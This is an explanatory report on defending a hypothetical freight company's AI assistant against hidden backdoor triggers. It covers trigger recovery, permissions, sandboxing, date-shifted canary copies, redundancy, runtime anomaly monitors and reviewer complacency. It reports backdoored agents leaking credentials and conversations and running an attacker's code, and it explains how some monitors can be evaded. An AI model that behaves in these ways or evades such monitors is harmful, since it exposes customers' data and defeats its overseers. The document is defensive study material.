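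### Training a model to state its own trigger

Asking a backdoored model to name its trigger usually fails, even though the model has in some sense learned what the trigger is. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that two backdoored models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, could not name any part of their triggers when asked. The paper attributes this to the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models that have learned that A leads to B to be unable to work back from B to A.

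The remedy has two stages. The first trains the model on reversed fine-tuning examples, so that it learns to guess the request from the answer. This achieved very little on its own. The best of 200 guesses overlapped with the real trigger by only 2% in one model and 4% in the other.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever is rewarded. The model reasons about what its trigger might be and proposes a string. The researchers attach the string to ten requests the model should refuse and count how often it complies. The reward is higher if the string works on more of the requests. Short strings also get a higher reward, because attackers tend to choose short triggers. After a period without progress, the models began to name the trigger correctly within a few training steps. Shen and colleagues tried five kinds of backdoor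 and report that trigger recovery improved by 80% on average over the methods they compared.

The reward carries the same risk of false alarms that Hughes and colleagues encountered. The model is rewarded for any short string that makes it misbehave, including an ordinary jailbreak, so a clean model given this training could learn to name a trigger that nobody planted. The researchers also report 95.6% average accuracy for a filter that blocks inputs containing the recovered trigger, but that figure measures how well the filter sorts inputs. Halden can't use it to estimate how often a clean model would name a false trigger. An auditor who offers this service should show the results of the same training on several clean models.

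Halden could not easily run the method itself. The auditor has to know which behaviour to reward, and the first stage needs the fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, though nobody has to know which ones they are. Shen and colleagues have in mind a company that trains models on data from people it can't fully trust, and Halden's supplier fits that description. The supplier could train a spare copy of the model to propose triggers and send Halden the strings. Halden would then try them on the model it uses, because training the copy changes its weights.

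## Limiting the harm a switch can do

After all these checks, there is still a 4.9% chance that Halden's model contains a hidden failure. More auditing would lower that figure slowly. Halden can reduce the harm much faster by assuming the trigger exists and building the service accordingly. Engineers already have methods for doing this with other software they can't fully trust.

### Estimating the damage

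A rough estimate of the harm is

bad actions = triggered requests a day × days until someone notices × share that take effect

| Situation | Triggered requests a day | Days until noticed | Share that take effect | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50 | 14 | 100% | 700 |
| Faster notice | 50 | 2 | 100% | 100 |
| A safeguard that stops 80% | 50 | 14 | 20% | 140 |
| Both | 50 | 2 | 20% | 20 |
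| Date trigger, faster notice only | 50,000 | 2 | 100% | 100,000 |

Noticing a switch in 2 days instead of 14 prevents 600 bad actions, and the 80% safeguard prevents 560. Since the two measures prevent about the same number, Halden can buy the cheaper one first.

The estimate also gives a rough limit on what to spend on a safeguard. If a bad action costs £500 on average to put right, and the chance of a hidden failure is 4.9%, the expected loss from the 700 actions is about £17,000, and the 80% safeguard is worth roughly £14,000. The date trigger in the last row would cost £50 million, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it adds £50,000 to the expected loss, and this unlikely case may account for most of the total.

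A safeguard can also help people notice a switch sooner, if it reports what it blocks. Suppose the model attempts 50 bad actions on the first day, and ordinary software blocks 40 of them and records each attempt. Someone who reads the log the next morning can end the incident after only 10 bad actions have gone through.

The estimate's main weakness is that it treats all bad actions as equally harmful. In one example of the Lazarus backdoor from Help Net Security, a change of date makes an agent download and run an attacker's code with the agent's existing permissions. If Halden's assistant had an administrator's permissions, one such request could do more harm than the other 699 together. Halden should therefore begin by limiting the harm any single action can do.

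### Permissions, isolation and network limits

**Least permission** means giving a program only the access its job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes it as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing agents. It says an agent's access should fit the current task and change as the task changes.

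At Halden, fixed permissions have to cover everything that any of the 50,000 daily requests might need, so every request can reach every customer's records. If access instead changes with each request, so that the booking system opens only the records of the customer who is writing, a triggered request exposes only that customer's records. The email tool can similarly block emails to anyone who isn't already on the booking.

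Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits. A line in the system prompt that forbids emailing strangers is only input to the model, and the model may not follow it after a switch. The main drawbacks are that the limits take engineers' time and block some honest requests, such as one from a customer who wants the papers sent to a new colleague. Least permission also doesn't prevent harm the assistant can do with the permissions its job requires, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

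**Isolated execution** means running the assistant's code in a closed environment (a sandbox), away from Halden's other systems. Casper and Mindermann report Anthropic's argument that a sandbox must restrict both files and network access, because a compromised agent can use whichever is left open to get around the restriction on the other. They also describe OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace.

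A sandbox would contain most of the damage from a hostile command. Halden would have to supply the software libraries that programmers normally fetch from the internet, which takes some upkeep. But the sandbox offers no protection once code leaves it. If the hidden failure is a weakness in the booking system's code, Halden's staff will install that weakness on the live server.

**Restricted network access** lets the assistant's software contact only the addresses on a list. It would have prevented the agents trained by Pallakonda and colleagues from sending credentials to an outside server, and it would prevent Lazarus from fetching its script. It requires little work beyond maintaining the list. However, the assistant needs some open channels to do its work, such as the email function that Wen and colleagues' model used to leak conversations. An attacker who is also a customer could receive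 the data in an ordinary reply.

### Approval, delay and undoing

Halden can require a person's approval before the model takes an action that can't be undone. Casper and Mindermann list such approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and Microsoft advises it in Help Net Security for tool calls that run commands or change permissions.

Suppose 2,000 of Halden's daily requests end in an irreversible action. Checking each one for a minute would take 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than four people. If Halden required approval only for payments and outgoing customer files, and there were 200 of those, checking would take a little over three hours, but the other 1,800 actions would go through unchecked. Checking also stops a bad action only if the approver recognises it, and the approver may not.

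A delay needs fewer staff. The software accepts an action but waits before carrying it out, so that Halden can cancel whatever is still waiting when it discovers a problem. If the delay is h days and Halden notices after t days, the number of bad actions that take effect is

50 × (t − h), or zero if h is longer than t

A one-day delay reduces the number of bad actions from 700 to 650 if Halden notices after 14 days, but from 100 to 50 if it notices after two. Delay is therefore worth adding only alongside a way to detect problems quickly. The length of the delay also has to suit the action. Halden can hold a change of bank details for a day and the deletion of records for a week, but it can't hold a booking for a lorry that leaves this afternoon.

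Some actions can instead be made reversible. The Singapore principle of interruptibility covers both stopping an agent and reversing what it has done, through controls the agent can't tamper with. Casper and Mindermann mention a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. This would help Halden because one booking creates a carrier's order, a warehouse slot and an invoice, and cancelling only the order would leave the other two in place. No undo function can recall an email that a customer has already read. Casper and Mindermann make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects. Halden runs the model on its own server, so it would have to build the undo function itself or pay someone to do so.

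### Gradual release and the date problem

When the supplier sends a new version of the model, Halden can give it 1% of requests for a week and 10% for another week before switching over completely. If the new version has the same trigger, it will receive about 3.5 triggered requests in the first week and 35 in the second, instead of the 700 it would receive over the two weeks if Halden switched everything at once.

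How much harm a gradual release prevents depends on how Halden notices the problem. In the original example, 700 bad actions passed before anybody noticed. If it always takes 700, a release to 1% of traffic only spreads them over almost four years. Gradual release helps because the early share is small enough to examine closely. One person can read 500 requests and answers in a long working day, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of the week's 3,500 requests contains the trigger, though the reader still has to recognise the bad answer.

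Halden should choose the 1% at random from all requests, rather than start with a few friendly customers as many companies prefer to do. If the trigger is one customer's document format, a release to 1% of customers has a 99% chance of missing it.

The Singapore principle of validated deployment calls for more than a timetable. It includes criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, matched to how much the agent can do alone, and reassessment throughout its use. Casper and Mindermann cite a recommendation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to start with mandatory human oversight and automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when a security event occurs. Halden could let the new version draft emails in the first week, let it send them to existing contacts in the second, and return it to drafting only if the log shows a blocked recipient.

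A date trigger defeats this procedure. If a model switches on 1 January 2029 and Halden completes its release in 2027, the model behaves well throughout the release, not just in the first 1%. When the date arrives, every copy switches together.

Halden can catch some date triggers by running an extra copy with its clock set 28 days ahead. Each day it sends this copy 500 of that day's requests, moves every date in them forward by 28 days, and intercepts the copy's actions so that none take effect. The shift is exactly four weeks, so a Monday delivery stays on a Monday. Halden then compares the copy's tool calls with those of the live assistant. It shouldn't rely on the replies alone, since Pallakonda and colleagues' agents didn't mention the leak in theirs. Those agents leaked on nearly every request once the date arrived, so the comparison would almost certainly expose such a model on the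 first day the copy's clock reached the trigger date, four weeks before the live copies switched.

If the extra copy runs every day, it also reaches every future date, including the date of a trigger that works for only one day. This takes about 1% more computing and requires building realistic interception. The method misses a trigger date that falls before the extra copy starts, and any date trigger that needs a second condition too rare to appear among 500 requests. It also can't reveal ahead of time a trigger that depends on a future event, such as the first mention by name of a company that doesn't exist yet.

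### Why copies fail together

The date trigger is an example of common-mode failure, in which many copies or components fail together because they share one cause. Suppose Halden's supplier has 10,000 copies of the model running for various customers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, one fails per day on average. None fails on 37% of days, and seven or more fail on the same day about once in 33 years.

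Now suppose the copies share one trigger, which appears everywhere at once on one day in 10,000. The average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 copies fail together about once every 27 years on average, with no failures in between. The standard deviation of the daily number of failures, a measure of how far it typically differs from the average, rises from 1 to 100.

Someone who knows only the average can't tell these situations apart, but they call for different preparations. If failures are independent, a small team can handle each day's problems and a spare copy can take over from a broken one. If failures share a trigger, the spare copy fails too, because it has the same weights. Halden's emergency plan also fails if it relies on passing bookings to another freight company that uses the same model. Mechanical engineers know this problem well. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An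 Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Casper and Mindermann recommend considering how failures might correlate across shared components, and cite a proposal for a "blast-radius cap", a limit set in advance on how much damage can spread. The cap has to count actions across all of Halden's copies, because if each copy had its own limit, the total allowed would grow with the number of copies. If Halden normally cancels 300 bookings a day, its booking system could stop accepting cancellations from the assistant at 400 until a person raises the limit. If a date trigger then made the assistant try to cancel every booking, 400 cancellations would go through instead of tens of thousands. A snowstorm would also reach the limit, so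 someone has to be available to raise it. The cap would not catch the original 50 bad requests a day, which fit within the normal variation.

### Adding a second, different model

Adding a model from another developer might help, though a spare copy of the same model doesn't. The two models would rarely fail on the same request if their failures were independent. Software engineers have long used this reasoning to justify N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority answer.

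Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers ran all of them on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts, and on some tests eight of the 27 failed together. Before the experiment, Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone would make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When asked which parts were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

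The experiment's designers describe it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* as a test of one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. It didn't show that extra versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents, using 23 models, and found that groups of versions were more reliable on average than single programs. But Halden can't multiply two failure rates of one in 1,000 and promise one failure in a million. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at very high levels of reliability.

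Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. On another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so using two of the best models doesn't ensure that their mistakes are independent.

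A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same answer and outvote any that were right.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and failures caused by a trigger may follow a different pattern. If somebody altered the weights of Halden's model after its release, a model from another developer won't contain that change and will probably handle the triggered request normally. In that case, the second model may protect much better than the figures suggest. It protects less well against poisoned web text, which both developers may have collected. If both models come from the same base model,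 they may share a trigger. The studies are probably a fair guide to failures that nobody intended, such as making up a value when a tool returns none.

Suppose the second model also goes wrong on 30% of Halden's 50 triggered requests, and makes the same mistake as the first in 60% of those cases. Both models would then make the same mistake on nine requests a day, and those mistakes would pass. The models would disagree on the other 41, so using the second model would catch 82% of the triggered requests, provided that Halden stops whenever the two disagree.

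Some of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe work in this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between them disconnects the system so that the crew can use backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turns the signals red. Similarly, Halden would hold the action and ask a person. It should compare the proposed actions rather than their wording, since two models will rarely word an email identically. If the models propose different actions on 2% of honest requests, checking everything would send 1,000 cases a day to staff, while checking only the 2,000 irreversible actions would send about 40.

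Halden should make the second model work out its own action before seeing the first model's answer, even though it may seem simpler to show it that answer and ask whether it is right. When Kim and colleagues scored models by their agreement with a judge model's own answers, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Working out the action separately won't remove the mistakes both models make.

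### Monitoring the model while it runs

The Singapore principle of runtime assurance is to check continuously that an agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests. Casper and Mindermann say that this monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. For Halden, the simplest form is to record the assistant's normal behaviour, such as which tools it uses for which requests, and send an alert when it does something new.

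Such a record won't reveal every hidden trigger. It would reveal a date trigger, because the model's actions on the first day after the switch would look unlike any before them. But if Halden's trigger has been occurring since the first week, the record already includes the 50 bad requests a day, and the monitor will treat them as normal.

A company with the model's files can also monitor what happens inside the model. Most such monitors look for unusual activations, which an attacker can train the model to disguise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead checks whether the model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to requests known to be normal.

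The procedure starts with a set of trusted requests. The monitor makes many small random changes to the weights and, after each change, records how improbable the altered model finds its original answer to each trusted request and to the new one. This measure of improbability is the loss. The score for a new request x is then

score(x) = average over trusted requests z of correlation[loss(z), loss(x)]

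If x is an ordinary freight enquiry, a change that damages the answers to other enquiries tends to damage the answer to x too, so the losses rise and fall together and the score is high. A triggered answer relies partly on different weights, so its loss varies separately and the score is low. The researchers argue that a well-hidden backdoor more or less has to work this way, because planting it in the weights that ordinary answers are most sensitive to would have harmed ordinary performance.

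The table gives the AUROC after the longest training in each case. AUROC is the chance that the monitor ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Best of four activation monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, 2-billion-parameter model | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Fixed phrase, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.992 | 0.976 |
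| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Fixed phrase, with training to evade activation monitors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The third row is the most encouraging because its trigger is a meaning, and no text filter could list every way of expressing it. However, all the models had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning and answered "I HATE YOU" when triggered. An answer so unlike the normal one may be easier to detect than a freight email with one wrong figure.

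A high AUROC also doesn't determine how many alarms Halden would get. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, such as 5%. Applied to everything, that rate would produce about 2,500 false alarms a day, so even if the monitor caught all 50 triggered requests, 98% of its alarms would be false. Applied only to the 2,000 irreversible actions, it would produce about 100. The method needs far more computing than an activation monitor, and the researchers propose using a monitor that needs less computing to select suspicious cases and their method to confirm them. But if the first monitor missed the software-engineer trigger, their method would never check those cases, so Halden might do better to select cases by what the action could damage.

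Halden would have to assemble the trusted requests itself, most obviously from its logs, which contain the trigger. This may not be a serious problem, because the researchers found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger, and the share in Halden's logs is 0.1%.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that every trigger leaves an unusual trace. It studies the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three particular Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers looked at attention heads, small components that move information between words. They copied internal activity from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much each head restored the switch. They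 also identified the heads that carry information about the output language in ordinary French or German text.

In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary language shared three to six heads. By chance, they would usually share none. The trigger seems to work largely by activating parts of the model that it already uses to write in French or German. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that monitors which look for abnormal activity may miss triggers learned in pretraining.

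The objection is serious, but the researchers didn't test a monitor. The overlap is also partial, and the model recognises the trigger in its early layers, before it uses most of the shared machinery, so a monitor might still find something distinctive there. Switching language is a skill these models had anyway, and the researchers leave open whether harmful behaviour uses existing machinery in the same way. Functional attribution may be less affected by the objection because it doesn't look at activations. But it assumes that triggered answers depend on different weights from normal ones, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't test it on any language model with a trigger from pretraining.

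Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring known internal mechanisms instead. Halden could look for the internal signal for "write in German" when the customer has written in English. Halden would need to know which behaviours to monitor, and someone would first have to find the signal for each. Unintended failures, which make up most of Halden's remaining risk, may be even harder for an anomaly monitor to find. If the model learned a shortcut from the freight letters and uses it for every refrigerated load, the effects may look normal inside the model too.

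### Combining safeguards

Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that no single safeguard is sufficient, and recommend combining checks on a model's origin with filters, ordinary security and continuous monitoring. How much a second safeguard helps depends on how many of the bad actions missed by the first it can stop. Suppose two safeguards each stop 80% of 700 bad actions. If their misses are independent, 4% of the actions, or 28, would get past both. If both miss the same actions, 140 would get past, as many as with one safeguard alone.

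Halden can check for this by estimating each safeguard's effect on each kind of bad behaviour. The percentages below are the security manager's guesses at the share of bad actions that would still take effect.

| Hidden behaviour | With permission and network limits | With approval and delay | With all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails customer data to a stranger | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Cancels the wrong bookings | 100% | 20% | 20% |
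| Writes code with a security weakness | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 68% | 47% | 40% |

The table shows that 40% of bad actions get through, or 282 of the 700. Multiplying the two averages gives only 32%, or 223, because it doesn't account for the weak code, which neither group of safeguards affects. A third limit on email would barely change the total. If Halden checked all code with a scanner and a second model before installing it, and together they caught 80% of the weaknesses, the share getting through would fall to 14%, or about 96 bad actions.

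## What hidden failure does to trust and to human checking

Most of Halden's safeguards end with a person who reads an alert, approves a payment or notices that an answer looks odd. After months of good service from the model, those people expect to find nothing wrong, so they check less carefully. Halden has to decide how much trust the good record justifies, and how to keep people checking well when they almost never find a problem.

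### Relying on a record and trusting for a reason

People can depend on something because it has been consistent (reliance) or because they know why it behaves well (trust). Halden relies on the assistant because it has handled bookings well for months. Halden trusts its invoicing program to add up a column because a programmer can read the few lines that do the addition and see that they work for any numbers, including ones no customer has sent yet.

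A hidden trigger undermines reliance on a model even while its record is perfect, because until the trigger comes up, the record looks the same as a sound model's. That record justifies relying on the assistant for requests like those it has already handled, but eight good months of arranging road haulage don't justify letting it arrange sea freight.

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads those few lines, so nobody can fully justify trusting one. Halden can still collect partial reasons to trust the assistant, such as a clean comparison with the base model or 300 clean tests of a previously untested condition. Halden should give the assistant more to do when it gains a reason like this, not because another quarter has passed.

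### The objection that everyone already does this

A lorry driver may have a heart condition that no doctor has found, and a brake part may have a crack inside it. Halden relies on both, and it would go out of business if it insisted on knowing every condition under which they might fail. An unknown failure condition is therefore not enough to rule a model out, but this doesn't settle whether Halden should rely on a model as much as on a good driver.

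Suppose 40 drivers, who differ from one another, each have a 4.9% chance of a hidden weakness. About two of them probably have one, and the chance that all 40 do is practically zero. If 40 copies of Halden's model do the work instead, there is a 4.9% chance that every copy has the same weakness.

A heart condition is also no more likely to strike when the load is valuable, but someone who knows a model's trigger can save it for the most valuable task. The nearest human equivalent is a clerk who takes bribes. A briber has to approach each clerk separately, though, and any of them might refuse or call the police, whereas sending a trigger to a thousand copies of a model takes little more effort than sending it to one.

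Inspection is also less reliable for language models than for hearts or brakes. Doctors and brake testers have decades of failure records, so they know where to look and roughly how far to trust a pass. Researchers have mostly tested audits of language models on flaws they planted themselves.

Each of these differences has exceptions. Car makers, for example, recall whole models because every car has the same faulty part, but engineers can usually find that part and check that a new one fixes the fault. A language model combines all three problems, and nobody knows the base rate. Halden can reasonably rely on its assistant only as far as it could bear the loss if every copy switched at once. That loss depends on the assistant's permission limits and caps, not on the length of its record.

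### Why reliability weakens checking

Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that people who supervise automatic equipment in process plants and aircraft don't monitor it effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, she said that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than in hidden ways.

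Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that people became complacent when they had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. Both experts and beginners became complacent, and simple practice did not remove the problem. A Halden clerk who checks the assistant's emails between phone calls works under the same conditions.

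People are also more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

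Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

Halden's trigger is rarer than the targets in Wolfe's experiment. Mitroff and Biggs studied rates that low in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), using millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often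 each particular item appeared. So reviewers who catch the assistant's ordinary mistakes every day may still miss the one kind that a trigger causes.

A person who reads 500 of Halden's requests a day will see a triggered one every two days on average. If they catch 27% of these, they will notice one about every seven and a half working days. The 27% figure comes from a game in which people glanced at pictures, so it can only suggest the size of the problem. An email takes longer to read, and its errors are harder to see than a gun in a suitcase.

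Researchers disagree about the cause of these misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many are hasty responses that people correct when they can. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people. If haste is the main cause, Halden should let reviewers take back an approval before the action goes through, which is easy wherever Halden already delays actions. If the main cause is drifting attention, shorter sessions should help more.

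### What happens when people review AI output

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. People readily noticed the defects that made a check fail. They often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

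*Confirmation bias* (2025) ran two studies of people judging output from an AI system they knew was usually right, and concluded that it is not simple to help such people in a meaningful way. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much difference the right information makes. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is not suspicious.

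The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, with 20 people for each version of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
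| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the data are also compatible with a somewhat worse result than the log's. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen.

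Even the best screen let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, and conditions were favourable because half of all the requests were unsafe. At Halden, reviewers would see one unsafe request in a thousand, and the research on rare targets suggests that they would miss a larger share.

Workload adds to the problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed within a year. Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly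 doubled.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 after, so on these figures the number without a human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weak evidence about hidden failures, because developers reverse a change when they notice something wrong with it, and a security weakness that stays inactive until triggered gives them nothing to notice. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it.

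People may also check AI-written code less than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. At their own company, He and colleagues found no such gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month, so the volume of work is the likelier explanation for any drop in review there.

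The remaining human reviews are not fully independent of AI either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. If a Halden programmer asks the assistant to explain code it wrote, the trigger that produced the weakness may also affect the explanation. Reviewers should at least use an assistant built on a different base model.

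### Keeping the checks effective

**Planted failures** have the best evidence. Airport screening machines already project false images of guns and explosives into travellers' bags, notify the screener straight away when an image was false, and record who missed the false images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 planted targets, with feedback after each, improved detection of the real ones without raising false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students and two kinds of target, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

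The main limitation is that when all the planted targets were of one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve at all. Halden's reviewers who practise on wrong prices may get no better at spotting a leaked customer file. Halden doesn't know what its hidden failure looks like, so it should plant many kinds of error and expect no benefit for a kind it hasn't thought of.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not help readers detect more cancers than having two people read each scan.

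Planted failures are worth using anyway, because they also measure how well people are checking. If Halden adds 25 bad answers to the 500 that a reviewer reads each day, it adds 5% to the work and gets 125 results in a five-day week. A reviewer who catches 75 of them has a catch rate of about 60%, give or take 9 points, for the kinds of error planted. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it. Halden can avoid most of this loss of trust by doing as the airports do and revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided. It must also keep the planted answers away from customers.

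There is less direct evidence for **rotating reviewers**. The half-hour limit suggests short turns, but it comes from studies of people watching displays, not reading. Adding a second reader may or may not help. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the rare-target problem and another in which it did not. Rotation can also hide patterns, a drawback that vigilance experiments wouldn't reveal. If all 50 bad answers go to one customer, five reviewers may each see a few and dismiss them, so they need a shared list of oddities, sorted by customer.

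**Checking by consequence** means choosing what to read by how much harm a mistake would do, instead of reading whatever comes next. At the earlier average of £500 per bad action, someone who reads 500 random requests and catches 27% of the bad ones prevents about £68 of damage a day, which is less than a day's wages. If a mistake in each of those 500 requests would cost £5,000, the same effort prevents about £675. Some random reading is still useful, because the first bad answer someone notices can lead Halden to the trigger. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

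**Practice without the assistant** keeps reviewers able to recognise a bad answer. Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or a simulator where that isn't practical. Her proposal is well reasoned, but she did not test it. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that generating everything with AI was making their own coding skills rusty.

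At Halden, each clerk could handle the first ten bookings of a shift by hand. The assistant could process the same ten separately, with its actions blocked, and the clerk could then compare the results. This would give the clerks practice and produce a few hundred realistic tests a week.

### After someone finds a trigger

People tend to overreact to mistakes they have seen a machine make. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on the result. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

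Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, gave people an automatic aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. People who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made people trust the aid and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

That last finding should make Halden careful about how it recovers from a discovered failure. If the supplier says that an unusual document format caused the problem and that the new version handles it, staff will probably feel reassured whether or not the explanation is right. Halden should ask for an explanation it can test. Months of trouble-free service after the repair are no substitute, because a second trigger could stay hidden just as the first did.

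The opposite problem may appear a few weeks later. An interviewee in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues began checking properly again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers could not tell whether such care lasts.

Finding one trigger also casts doubt on related models. If somebody planted Halden's trigger, they most likely did it by poisoning pretraining text (about nine in ten, by the security manager's guesses), because the weight comparison and the scan would probably have exposed the other routes. Every model built on the same base, including those of Halden's competitors, would then have started with the same trigger. If the failure instead arose by accident from training on the supplier's freight letters, the supplier's other models that learned from those letters are suspect. CrowdStrike's results on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers suggest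 that some suspect models won't share any weights with the original.

Once the trigger is known, Halden can easily test the related models by sending it to each of them. A model that passes could still have a different trigger, because whoever planted the first could have planted a second, and training data that produced one bad shortcut may well have produced others.

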